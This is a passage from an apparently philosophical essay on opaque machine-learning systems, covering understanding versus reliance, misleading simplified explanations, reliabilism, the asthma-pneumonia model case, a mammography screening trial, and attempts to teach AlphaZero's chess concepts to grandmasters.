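Critics have pointed out that the comparison proves less than this. Three plants in equally poor soil may grow to different heights because they get different amounts of water. That shows water matters, but better soil might have helped all three. The critics also reject the comparison with factorials. A climate scientist who ignores how the computer finds a factorial still knows exactly what a factorial is, whereas nobody can state the function a trained network computes, except by pointing to the network.

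The most serious objection is that people may have to look inside a network to find out whether the link is good. Sullivan mentions a network that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. In 2018 members of the group that built the melanoma network reported that their algorithm seemed more likely to call a mole malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, since photographs of malignant moles more often had one. Doctors' knowledge about moles does not support a judgement based on a ruler. Sullivan suggests checking with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affect the output most. But Julius Adebayo and colleagues found in 2018 that some kinds of saliency map hardly change when researchers replace a network's trained weights with random ones, so a sensible-looking map is not enough to show that the link is good.

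Sullivan is right that transparency alone is not enough for understanding. The three rules that Rudin compared with COMPAS are clear, but they do not explain why young men get arrested more often. Sullivan's critics are also right that someone who does not know which features a network uses can't be sure what the outside evidence supports.

Sullivan's later work partly allows for this. In *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, she argues that when a mistake would do more harm, people need both stronger outside evidence and a more transparent model. In *Do ML models represent their targets?*, she compares networks in science with highly simplified "toy" models like Schelling's. *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (Jensen 2026) instead treats these networks as phenomenological models, which describe patterns in observations without giving the mechanism behind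 them. This seems to fit Deep Patient better, because Schelling's rules propose a cause of segregation, whereas Deep Patient's success shows that people can predict schizophrenia from records but doesn't propose a cause.

### When a simplified explanation misleads

Since few people can follow a large network's calculation, developers often explain the network with a simpler model that imitates it. Páez defends this practice with Elgin's idea of a falsehood that is true enough. A subway map distorts distances and tunnel positions to make it easier to use, but it has to show the right stations and connections. A simplified model can likewise be inaccurate in some ways and still help people understand the network.

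A common method is to vary an input slightly, watch how the output changes, and fit a straight line to the results. Suppose that a network scores a patient's risk from their temperature t in degrees Celsius, and that its calculation happens to amount to

risk = 1 + (t − 37)²

For a patient with a temperature of 39 degrees, the score is 5 and rises by about 4 points per degree. The straight-line explanation is therefore

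risk ≈ 5 + 4(t − 39)

At 39.5 degrees, the line gives 7 and the network gives 7.25, which is close enough for most purposes. At 35 degrees, the line gives −11 and the network gives 5. A nurse who learned from the explanation that lower temperatures are always safer would miss a patient with hypothermia.

The line is true enough for patients with a fever, but it misleads anyone who does not know that it applies only to them. Páez therefore asks developers to make simplified models as faithful as possible and to be completely open about their limits. Users must also be able to understand the result, and Páez complains that researchers rarely test this. One study he cites compared several formats, but it used very simple examples and only 51 business students. None of the many methods in a large survey came with an experiment on how long people take to understand them.

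A simplification can also predict a model's outputs well and still be wrong about how the model produces them. Claude 3.5 Haiku described its addition as carrying the 1, which gives the same answers as the method it actually used. That description is good enough for someone who only wants the sum of 36 and 59, but it would mislead someone trying to predict which sums the model will get wrong, because the two methods can fail on different problems.

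Páez thinks that people who know only which inputs go with which outputs have a limited kind of understanding, even if they can experiment with the inputs. They are generalising from past cases, and the pattern may not hold when the data change. They need some grasp of how a network works to say what it would do in new conditions, and why. This seems right for doctors and judges. Páez accepts that people choosing a film from a list of recommendations can do without this knowledge.

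### Overestimating one's own understanding

People are poor judges of whether they understand something. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published twelve studies of what they called the *illusion of explanatory depth*. In the first, 16 graduate students at Yale rated on a scale from 1 to 7 how well they understood a long list of things, mostly devices. They then explained in writing, step by step, how a few of them work, such as a zipper, a flush toilet or a cylinder lock, and rated themselves again. Next they answered a question that tests understanding, such as how to pick the lock, and rated themselves a third time. Finally, they read an expert's explanation and rated how much they had known at the start.

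The ratings fell by roughly a point once people had tried to explain. A second study with 33 undergraduates had a similar result, and ratings still fell when the researchers warned people in advance that they would have to explain. The drop was much smaller for facts such as the capitals of countries, and Rozenblit and Keil found none for the plots of films or for procedures such as baking biscuits. People therefore seem to overestimate their grasp of *how things work* in particular. Many of the participants were students at one elite university, but other researchers have since found the illusion in other groups.

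Explanations of AI can produce the same illusion. Michael Chromik and colleagues (2021) showed people without technical training how much each fact about a loan applicant had contributed to an AI system's decision. In studies with 40 and 107 participants, people thought they understood the system less well after the researchers tested them on it.

Knowing that experts understand something can also make people feel that they understand it themselves. In experiments by Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb (2016), people read about invented natural phenomena, such as glowing rocks. They rated their own understanding higher when the text said that scientists had explained the phenomenon, even though it did not give the explanation. The effect disappeared when the text said that the scientists were keeping their explanation secret. Nora could easily make this mistake about her phone, since she knows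 that engineers understand it and that she could look up how it works.

In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett argue that scientists who rely on AI risk similar mistakes. They may take a system's accurate predictions for their own understanding. They may also believe they are exploring every promising hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit the tools, or assume the tools reflect no particular point of view. Messeri and Crockett fear that scientists will produce more while understanding less. Their article draws on earlier work in psychology and on scientists' hopes for AI, and reports no new experiment.

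Later studies support parts of the argument. Daniela Fernandes and colleagues gave 246 people 20 logic problems from a law school admission test and let them use ChatGPT. The participants got about three more right than people usually do without help, but overestimated their scores by about four. This is evidence that people are overconfident when they work with AI. However, the study measured how well participants judged their scores rather than their understanding, and they were not scientists at work.

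Qianyue Hao and colleagues (2026) examined about 41 million research papers. Scientists who used AI published around three times as many papers as those who did not, but research using AI covered about a 5% narrower range of topics. The narrower range fits the worry about exploring too few hypotheses. The figures do not prove that AI caused the narrowing, because scientists may have adopted it first in fields with plenty of data and well-established questions. The researchers also did not test whether the scientists understood their results.

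## When it is reasonable to accept outputs without understanding them

It can be reasonable to rely on something without understanding it, though in some cases it is reckless. People depend every day on medicines, lifts and colleagues whose workings they could not explain. A hospital that refused to use a diagnostic network until somebody fully understood it might wait for decades, and some patients would die of diseases the network could have detected.

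### Acceptance and belief

In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen distinguished accepting a claim from believing it. Belief is a disposition to feel that the claim is true, which people usually cannot choose, whereas acceptance is a policy of using the claim as a premise when deciding what to do or think. A defence lawyer can accept for the purposes of a trial that her client is innocent while privately doubting it.

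Accepting an output is a policy, so people can limit it to certain decisions. A radiologist might accept a network's scores when deciding which scans to read first, but not when deciding who needs surgery.

Bas van Fraassen had earlier written of "accepting" scientific theories. According to *The Scientific Image* (1980), scientists who accept a theory commit to working with it, but need only believe that it is *empirically adequate*, meaning right about everything people can observe. They can remain neutral on what it says about things nobody can observe.

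Van Fraassen recommends neutrality only about what nobody can observe. Developers can record every weight and activation in a neural network, so his view gives them no reason to ignore its insides. A good result on 5,000 test patients is also only evidence that the network's outputs are empirically adequate, because empirical adequacy covers every case, including future ones.

The advice to "just accept it" covers three attitudes that need different justifications. A tourist who orders dinner with a translation app is relying on an output for now, which takes little evidence because a mistake would only mean getting the wrong meal. A doctor who relies on a blood-testing machine is trusting a process with a known record, and needs some reason to think that the next sample is like the earlier ones. Somebody who decides that there is no point in finding out how neural networks work is giving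 up on the question. They would have to show that an explanation is out of reach or would be worthless, and they can't show either by pointing to a good record. In physics, the slogan "shut up and calculate" similarly blurs the difference between using a theory and giving up on understanding what it means.

### Tested accuracy before explanation

Aspirin worked long before anyone could explain how. Bayer began selling it in 1899, and in 1971 the pharmacologist John Vane showed that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances involved in pain, fever and inflammation. Doctors who refused to prescribe it until then would have left many people in pain for no good reason.

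In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London uses aspirin as an example to argue that medicine often rightly puts tested accuracy before explanation. Medical theories about causes are frequently incomplete or wrong, so a treatment with a convincing explanation may be worse than one that has no explanation but has passed a good test. London would restrict AI systems to specific tasks for which somebody has verified their accuracy, but he would not also require an explanation.

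A good explanation can mislead people badly, as one did in heart medicine. People who have irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so in the 1980s doctors gave many of them drugs that suppress irregular beats. The drugs did suppress the beats, but in a trial published in 1991, 63 of the 755 patients who took encainide or flecainide died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

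In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan argues that people want interpretability mainly as a means to other ends, such as checking whether a decision was justified or whether a system discriminates, and that they can often achieve those ends in other ways. To test for discrimination, for example, an auditor can send a lender pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the decisions.

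Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* (2016) describes an insurance company that chose readable rules over a more accurate network. Every percentage point of accuracy mattered to the company, but its staff could relate to the rules. By Krishnan's standard, the company should be able to say what it gained by giving up accuracy, and feeling comfortable with the rules is a weak justification.

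The comparison with aspirin makes many AI systems look more trustworthy than they are, though. People trust aspirin because of its effects on those who took it, but they often trust a network because its outputs closely match old records. Developers may also update a network every few weeks, whereas aspirin has been the same substance since 1899.

Aspirin had been used successfully for eighty years when, around 1980, American studies linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness that affects the brain and liver of children recovering from flu or chickenpox. Researchers found the link by comparing children who had the syndrome with children who had similar infections without it. Cases became very rare once parents stopped giving children aspirin, although nobody fully understands the mechanism still. People can therefore discover and avoid a hidden failure without being able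 to explain it, as long as someone keeps checking for such failures.

### Reliability without transparency

Reliabilism is the view that a belief can be justified because the process that produced it is reliable, even if the believer cannot explain the process. The philosopher Alvin Goldman set out the best-known version in 1979. On this view, people were justified in believing what they saw long before anyone knew how the retina works.

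In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied the idea to computer simulations and called the result *computational reliabilism*. They named four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- verification and validation, which means checking that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements;
- robustness analysis, which means checking whether different models give the same result;
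- the history of successful and unsuccessful uses of similar methods;
- the knowledge of the experts who build and use the simulation.

Durán (2026, first released in 2025) extends the view to machine learning in the chapter *Beyond Transparency*. He argues that a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable system produced it, meaning one whose outputs are right most of the time. He sorts the evidence for reliability into the technical performance of the algorithm, the scientific practices around it, and the social processes by which researchers come to regard a method as reliable.

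One of Durán's examples is a system from the company BenevolentAI, which searched biomedical data early in the Covid pandemic and helped researchers identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment. Someone who wants transparency would justify the choice with the system's diagram of how the drug acts on particular proteins, while Durán would ask whether the system as a whole is reliable. Doctors could justify using the drug without relying on either, because they could test it. In a British trial of about 8,000 hospital patients, 12% of those who received baricitinib died, compared with 14% of those who did not.

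Durán argues that a high test score does not by itself make a system reliable. In 2016 two computer scientists, Wu and Zhang, trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from other people. It reached an AUC of 0.954, which means that, given a random photograph from each group, the network would rank the criminal's photograph as more likely to show a criminal about 95% of the time. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original labels matched some real pattern in the photographs. Durán still considers the classifier unreliable. He points out that people can get high accuracy by selecting the data and adjusting the settings, and that Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the planets' positions well although it was wrong about how they move.

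Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West later suggested that the network may have been detecting something close to a smile. The photographs of people without convictions came from the web, where people tend to post flattering pictures, while police had supplied many of the others.

The example supports Durán's claim that a score is not enough, but it also shows how much he must rely on his other evidence. Duede doubts that anyone has yet established a way to show that a network's outputs are reliable without appealing to its internal logic or its past accuracy. He accepts that past accuracy is some evidence, but thinks it falls short of what scientists in most fields require before they treat a result as established.

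A system that works "most of the time" may also be unreliable for some groups of patients. Suppose it has made no mistakes on 1,000 patients chosen at random. By a standard calculation, we can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 0.3%. But if only 20 of those patients were pregnant, we can be 95% confident only that its error rate for pregnant patients is below about 14%. A doctor with a pregnant patient needs the figure for pregnant patients as well as the overall one.

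### Asteroids and black holes

Astronomers collect data faster than they can analyse it, so they have started to rely on opaque neural networks. The Event Horizon Telescope, for example, is an array of radio dishes around the world. It published its image of the black hole in the galaxy M87 in 2019, using data from 2017, but didn't publish an image from the 2018 data until 2024.

In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) argue that Event Horizon Telescope scientists could safely use opaque methods to catch up. They give an encouraging example from the Hubble Space Telescope. Researchers trained a network on classifications by more than 11,000 volunteers, who had identified 1,488 asteroid trails in Hubble's pictures. When the researchers ran the network on the full archive, it picked out 2,487 possible new trails, and they confirmed 1,701 of them.

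Experts confirmed only 68% of the network's finds, which would be a poor record if people had to trust the system blindly. It was good enough here because an expert could look at each picture and reject the mistakes without knowing how the network recognised a trail.

Black holes are a harder case because nobody can look at one and compare. The telescope's dishes capture only a small part of the information needed for a full image, so many images fit the data and an algorithm has to fill the gaps. The scientists therefore use several independent methods. They trust the ring around the black hole because it appears consistently, but not the positions of the bright spots on it, which vary between methods.

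Doboszewski and Elder propose four conditions for trusting an opaque method in this field:

1. Its training data must cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities.
2. Researchers must keep track of biases that their choices may have introduced.
3. They must test the method in a domain they have already explored by other means.
4. If they go beyond that domain, the method's results must agree with results from independent methods.

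One network shows why the first condition is needed. It used data on a single simulated galaxy to estimate how much matter the universe contains. It was accurate to within about 10% on galaxies from the simulation it was trained on, but it failed on galaxies from another simulation. Because the network is opaque, nobody could easily tell why.

A method called PRIMO has trouble meeting the fourth condition. It learned from 30,720 simulated snapshots how fine details usually go with coarse ones, and used this to produce an image of the M87 black hole about twice as sharp as the original. Doboszewski and Elder would not treat the extra details as reliable, because they are too fine for the telescope to resolve and no other method can confirm them. They do not consider PRIMO's learning method opaque, and it isn't a neural network, but its weakness is that the details come from the simulations.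 For the black hole at the centre of our own galaxy, no simulation passed all 11 tests set by the telescope's scientists, who could not tell which assumptions caused the failures.

The Event Horizon Telescope has not yet used machine learning in its official images, so the four conditions remain a proposal. Doboszewski and Elder also note that mistakes in astronomy rarely hurt anyone.

### The asthma rule

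Mistakes in medicine hurt people. In the mid-1990s, a large American project studied whether machine learning could help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. A model would predict each patient's risk of dying. Doctors could then admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home, where care is cheaper and, for them, safer. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) describes what went wrong.

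One of the project's datasets covered 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom died. It contained 46 facts about each patient, such as age, blood pressure and whether they had asthma. The researchers trained their models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. Neural networks were the most accurate models tested. On another of the project's datasets, they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, the standard statistical method.

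The project also tried a program that learned readable rules. It was less accurate than the networks, but people could check what it had learned. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, yet the rule described a real pattern in the records. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A model that used this pattern to decide which patients could stay at home would have denied patients with asthma the intensive care that lowered their risk.

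Measuring accuracy on the held-out patients could not reveal this, because they had received the same intensive care. In an invented example, 5% of asthma patients die if they go to intensive care and 20% die if they stay at home. The table compares two models on 1,000 such patients.

| | Model that rates asthma as low risk | Corrected model |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths it predicts | 50 | 200 |
| Deaths in the hospital records | 50 | 50 |
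| Deaths if the patients stay at home | 200 | 200 |

The dangerous model looks perfect when checked against the records, while the safe one seems to make serious errors. Testing on a million more patients from the same hospitals would only add to the misleading evidence for the dangerous model.

The researchers decided not to use the neural networks on patients. Caruana and colleagues explain that the researchers knew several ways to correct how a network handled asthma, but worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received unusually aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same false pattern about asthma, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

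A defender of black boxes could reasonably reply that, for a small table of data, nobody has to open a network to find such patterns. You can change a patient's asthma entry from "no" to "yes" and see whether the predicted risk falls. It would be easy to test each of 46 facts this way, though there are also 1,035 pairs of facts, and larger combinations soon become too numerous to test. The reply is much less convincing for a network that reads X-rays or doctors' notes, because nobody has a complete list of things to change.

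Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the same 14,199 patients with a more accurate kind of readable model. It adds up a separate score for each fact, plus scores for a few pairs:

log-odds of death = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + scores for pairs

Here b is a baseline, x₁, x₂ and so on are the facts about the patient, and each f is a curve a doctor can look at. Log-odds are another way of writing a probability. An average patient has log-odds of about −2.2, or a 10% risk. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1, which would raise that patient's risk to about 23% or more.

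The model had 56 of these scores and an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. Like the earlier models, it rated asthma as protective, but anyone could see this on the graph and either delete the score or redraw it. On the graphs, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. Nobody on the original project had noticed either pattern. This supports Rudin's case for interpretable models, at least for data in tables.

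In a talk on the same problem, Caruana (2017) imagined a model trained on a million patients, with an AUC of 0.95, and said a human expert must be able to understand and edit it before anyone uses it on patients. London could answer that the failure was in the testing. The researchers had measured how well the models predicted deaths under existing care, but doctors needed to know who could safely stay at home. A randomised trial could have measured that directly. But such a trial would have exposed patients to the model's mistakes, so doctors would first need some reason to think the model was safe. The two positions are compatible if people examine a model as far as they can before a trial and insist on the trial before they use it widely.

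### Intellectual debt

The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain calls it *intellectual debt* when people use an answer now and leave the explanation for later. In a 2019 essay in The New Yorker, he accepts that this debt can be worth taking on, as it was with aspirin, but he worries about what happens when people combine many systems that nobody can explain.

One of Zittrain's examples involves two booksellers on Amazon. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that one was asking $1.7 million for a book about fly genetics and the other $2.1 million. The first seller's software set its price slightly below the second's, at 0.9983 times as much. The second seller's software set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Each round of changes therefore multiplied both prices by about 1.27. A price that started at $100 would pass $1.7 million after 41 rounds.

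Either rule would have been harmless if the other seller had set prices by hand. Anyone who saw both rules together could have predicted the result by multiplying two numbers, which would not have been possible if two neural networks had set the prices.

Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, because 10 systems form 45 pairs and 100 form 4,950. Each system's own record may not help much either. A network's good record of summarising doctors' medical notes is weak evidence about how it will handle notes that another network wrote.

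It can also be hard to tell which part of a combined system caused a failure. The computer scientist Sanjeev Arora told Nautilus that engineers usually understand a machine's components before they put them together, so they can adjust the one that doesn't suit its surroundings. People who have combined several opaque networks may know only that the whole system gave a bad answer.

### What a good record leaves out

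Understanding a system helps with four practical tasks that a good record leaves difficult.

| Task | With only a record | With some understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing when it will fail | Use the error rates from conditions that somebody has tested | Predict trouble in conditions that nobody has tested |
| Repairing it | Retrain it, then test everything again | Change the part that is wrong |
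| Using it on a new kind of case | Run a new test | Judge beforehand whether it is likely to work |
| Noticing that it has changed | Wait for the errors to show up | Watch the things it depends on |

In 1996, Adrian Thompson of Sussex University designed a circuit using software that rearranged its components thousands of times until it could tell two audio tones apart almost perfectly. The finished circuit used fewer components than a human engineer would have needed. Some of them were not connected to the rest, but the circuit stopped working without them. It failed completely when Thompson copied the design onto other components or when the room temperature changed. After several experiments, he discovered that it depended on slight electromagnetic interference between neighbouring parts. Someone who had known this from the start could have predicted both failures, which no number of successful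 trials at one temperature would have revealed.

A change outside the pneumonia models could have made them fail, such as a hospital no longer sending asthma patients to intensive care. A doctor who knew that the models' predictions depended on that care would have stopped trusting them for these patients the same day, while someone who knew only the models' track record would have found out when more of the patients died.

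Explaining aspirin also made it more useful. Doctors already suspected that aspirin could prevent heart attacks by making blood less likely to clot, but Vane's discovery led to an explanation of why a small daily dose is enough. Aspirin permanently disables an enzyme in platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot. Platelets live about ten days and cannot make more of the enzyme, so the effect lasts for the rest of their lives. Understanding this also helps explain why ibuprofen can interfere with aspirin if someone takes it first, because ibuprofen temporarily occupies the place on the enzyme where aspirin acts. Doctors would have missed these benefits if they had taken seventy years of success as a reason to stop asking how aspirin works.

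People do not need to understand a system completely to get these advantages. Thompson needed to know only about the interference, and the doctors only about intensive care. In each case, that one fact was more useful than many more successes under the old conditions would have been. But the heart drugs show that an explanation can be wrong about what matters, so people still have to test the predictions they draw from it.

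### When acceptance is enough

These cases suggest that it is reasonable to act on outputs that nobody can explain when five conditions hold:

1. Somebody has tested the system on the decision people will use it for, and measured the results that matter.
2. The new cases resemble the tested ones, including in any groups of people for whom the system might work differently.
3. Somebody can catch mistakes in time, by checking the outputs or comparing them with an independent method.
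4. People monitor the results, and repeat the tests when the system or its surroundings change.
5. The mistakes that get through are likely to do less harm than going without the system.

Strength in one condition can make up for weakness in another. The asteroid network was wrong about nearly a third of its finds, but experts checked them all. A computer can check every step of a machine-made proof written in a formal language, so mathematicians can accept the theorem even if the program that found the proof has a poor record.

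How strictly to apply the conditions depends on the stakes. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, observes that people demand very thorough justifications from one another in law and safety-critical work but are more relaxed elsewhere. It seems sensible to treat decisions that rely on AI the same way.

Catching mistakes is especially difficult when a system acts on its own. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, imagine security software that wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat. A guard who reviews the video may catch the mistake. If the same software controls a weapon that is out of radio contact, nobody can stop it. People may also be unable to set safe limits on its use in advance, because they do not know which mistakes are possible. Wood and Rebera recommend training people to judge well when to deploy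 such systems, but good judgement does little to prevent a mistake that nobody could have anticipated.

Breast cancer screening in Sweden comes close to meeting all five conditions. In the MASAI trial, led by the radiologist Kristina Lång, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with AI or to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, a neural network program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist normally read the mammograms that scored 9 or below, and two read those that scored 10. The researchers published the detection results in 2025 and the two-year follow-up results in 2026.

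| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed later, before the next screening | 82 | 93 |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. The last row, on cancers that appear between screenings, therefore matters most. These cancers tend to be more dangerous, and screening is meant to prevent them. The AI group had slightly fewer. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the results make it unlikely that AI increased these cancers by more than about 18%.

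The trial therefore tested the right decision and measured an important result, which the pneumonia project could not do with old records. A radiologist also looked at every mammogram and could disagree with the program, but nobody had to explain why a particular mammogram scored 10.

The evidence that new cases will resemble the tested ones is weaker. The women all lived in Sweden, the clinics used mammography machines from one manufacturer, and most of the radiologists were fairly experienced. A clinic that has different machines or less experienced staff, or that installs a new version of the program, should check its own results before relying on the trial's. A clinic that wanted the program to clear low-scoring mammograms without a human reader would need a new trial, because at least one person read every mammogram in this one.

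## Whether people can learn what machines find

Relying on a system that nobody can explain is easier to defend if somebody may explain it later, as happened with aspirin. But some scientists expect that people will never be able to explain the most capable AI systems. In *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?*, a short comment in Nature Reviews Physics, Schwartz (2022) calls the wish to understand AI in human terms short-sighted and blames it on a bias towards our own species.

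### Synapses and top quarks

Schwartz, a theoretical physicist at Harvard, begins by comparing the sizes of brains and language models. A honeybee's brain has about 1 billion synapses (connections between neurons), a cat's has about 10 trillion and a person's about 100 trillion. Google's then-new language model PaLM had 540 billion parameters. Schwartz estimated that such models were growing tenfold every year, whereas our ancestors' brains took 10 million years to grow threefold. He therefore expected language models to match the human brain in size within a few years and be well past it by the end of the decade. He writes that we would not expect to teach calculus to a cat, and asks why we should expect machines to explain things to us.

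His main example comes from particle physics. Top quarks fall apart almost at once, so physicists have to identify them from the particles they leave behind. The traditional method is to look for features that theory predicts, such as signs of a W boson. A neural network that learns from simulated collisions, without any theory, does significantly better. Physicists have tried to explain its success by finding a few readable measurements that, combined properly, would work as well. According to Schwartz, the network always does better than those measurements alone, and this extra margin is the key to its power. He expects the gap to widen, so that any hope of understanding AI "will exponentially fade". He welcomes this, and looks forward to reading research by machines that goes beyond what he can follow.

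The argument from size is weak. Models grew about threefold in two years, from GPT-3's 175 billion weights in 2020 to PaLM's 540 billion in 2022. Tenfold growth every year would have made that a hundredfold. Counting connections is also a poor way to rank minds. PaLM had about a twentieth as many as a cat, yet Schwartz credits a version of it with answering college-level science questions. AlphaZero, with tens of millions of weights, would rank far below the honeybee, but no human can beat it at chess.

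The top-quark example is more interesting, but the network's extra margin could have several causes. The network may use a concept that physicists lack. It may add up thousands of small clues, each of which a physicist would recognise. Or it may exploit quirks of the simulation it learned from, as the network that estimated the amount of matter in the universe seems to have done. Physicists would be like the cat only if the network used a concept they lack. They couldn't keep thousands of small clues in mind, but they could still find out what kind of clues they were and why they helped.

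Schwartz also points out that physicists rely on symmetry and good notation, such as Feynman diagrams, to make their theories manageable, and that a machine may not need either. He may be right about machines, but what people can understand does not depend only on how fast brains evolve. Feynman diagrams let physicists do calculations they had failed at a few years earlier.

### Cognitive closure

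The comparison with the cat illustrates what McGinn, in a 1989 paper on consciousness, called *cognitive closure*. A kind of mind is cognitively closed to something if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to grasp that thing. Monkeys can grasp things that rats cannot, and people can grasp things that monkeys cannot, so it would be surprising if the human mind had no limits. McGinn stressed that whatever lies beyond those limits need not be miraculous, and another kind of mind might find it easy to understand.

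McGinn argued that people cannot understand the link between brain and consciousness because of how we learn about each. We know experiences only through introspection and the brain only through the senses, and he thought neither could give us the concept that connects the two. Schwartz offers no comparable reason for thinking that people cannot understand what a network has learned about top quarks. Physicists can record every number inside the network, change any of them and see what happens.

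The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected to McGinn that a monkey is not baffled by electrons, because it cannot even understand the questions about them. People can ask why a network classified a collision as it did, which makes the comparison with animals less persuasive, though it does not guarantee that we could understand the answer. A person can also carry out any single step of a network's calculation with a pencil, whereas a cat cannot do any step of a calculus problem.

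So if some machine knowledge is permanently out of reach, the most likely reason is that understanding it would mean keeping too many things in mind at once. That could be a real limit, but it is less absolute than McGinn's, because people can often get round it by writing things down, dividing up the work or finding a better way to organise the subject.

### Teaching as a test of understanding

Mario Krenn and colleagues took nearly the opposite position in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022), published in the same journal. As Schwartz summarises it, they argue that a machine that understands something should be able to pass its knowledge on to a human. They suggest a test in which a teacher, either a person or a machine, explains a theory to a student, and a referee then questions them both.

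Schwartz compares this to a saying often attributed to Ernest Rutherford, that you do not understand a scientific idea unless you can explain it to a child. He replies that a child and a Nobel laureate have the same mental capacity on the scale of evolution, so being able to teach a child is no evidence that teaching would work across a much larger gap.

This is a good objection to defining understanding as the ability to teach. A physicist who fails to teach calculus to a cat still understands calculus. People can also learn why planets seem to move backwards from an orrery, which understands nothing. But Krenn and his colleagues could drop the definition and still demand that machines help people learn. Whether that demand is realistic depends on how often people do learn from machines, which researchers can measure.

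### Four grandmasters

The most direct experiment used chess. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked inside AlphaZero for ideas that human players do not seem to use and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. A version of the work appeared in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2025.

AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations while its network evaluates the positions. The researchers took a continuation that AlphaZero preferred and several that it rejected, and recorded the network's internal values along each. They then searched for a *concept vector*, a list of weights that gives the preferred continuation a higher weighted sum than the rejected ones at every step. For example, suppose there are only two internal values, 3 and 1 in the preferred continuation and 1 and 2 in a rejected one. Weights of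 1 and 0 give sums of 3 and 1, so they pick out something the preferred continuation has more of. The layer they mainly used has 16,384 values, and they favoured vectors that give most of these a weight of zero.

Most vectors found in this way are useless or stand for something players already know, so the researchers filtered them.

- **Difficulty.** They used only positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move.
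- **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves for a concept, trained it on examples of that concept and tested it on new ones. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
- **Novelty.** They checked whether they could reconstruct the vector more accurately from the network's internal values on AlphaZero's games than from its values on human games. This removed another 27.1% of those left.

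Of every 1,000 candidates, about 17 would survive the last two filters.

One surviving concept involves improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn advance, then moved it to the same square. The pawn advance weakened the defences around the opponent's king, so in one continuation AlphaZero could give up its queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better game. Players have long used bishops to provoke pawn moves, but they rarely give up a queen for a slow, positional advantage. The grandmaster called AlphaZero's move "clever" and could explain why it worked.

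Each grandmaster attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's answers, and then attempted new puzzles on the same three or four concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages and the number of puzzles.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
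| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

All four grandmasters improved, raising their combined score from 13 out of 52 to 24 out of 52, though the fourth improved by only one puzzle. The puzzles before and after were different, and Schut and colleagues accept that some may have been harder than others. The study also had no comparison group of players who studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions, so the grandmasters may simply have learned to expect unusual moves. When the researchers ran this comparison with neural networks as the students, the networks that trained on unrelated positions improved much less.

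Sometimes the teaching failed. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move for a concept before the lesson but rejected its move in a later puzzle on the same concept. That puzzle required valuing space over winning back a pawn. Other grandmasters mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then played something else, perhaps because they trusted their usual principles more.

The experiment is modest evidence that people can learn something new from a machine far better than they are. It can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the researchers chose concepts that another student had already learned. AlphaZero also wasn't the teacher in Krenn's sense, because people extracted the ideas and chose the examples, and nobody gave the grandmasters an explanation in words.

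### A proof that nobody can read through

In chess, it is hard to tell whether a player who finds the right move has understood it. The difference between being right and understanding is clearer in mathematics, because people can be certain that a theorem is true without knowing why.

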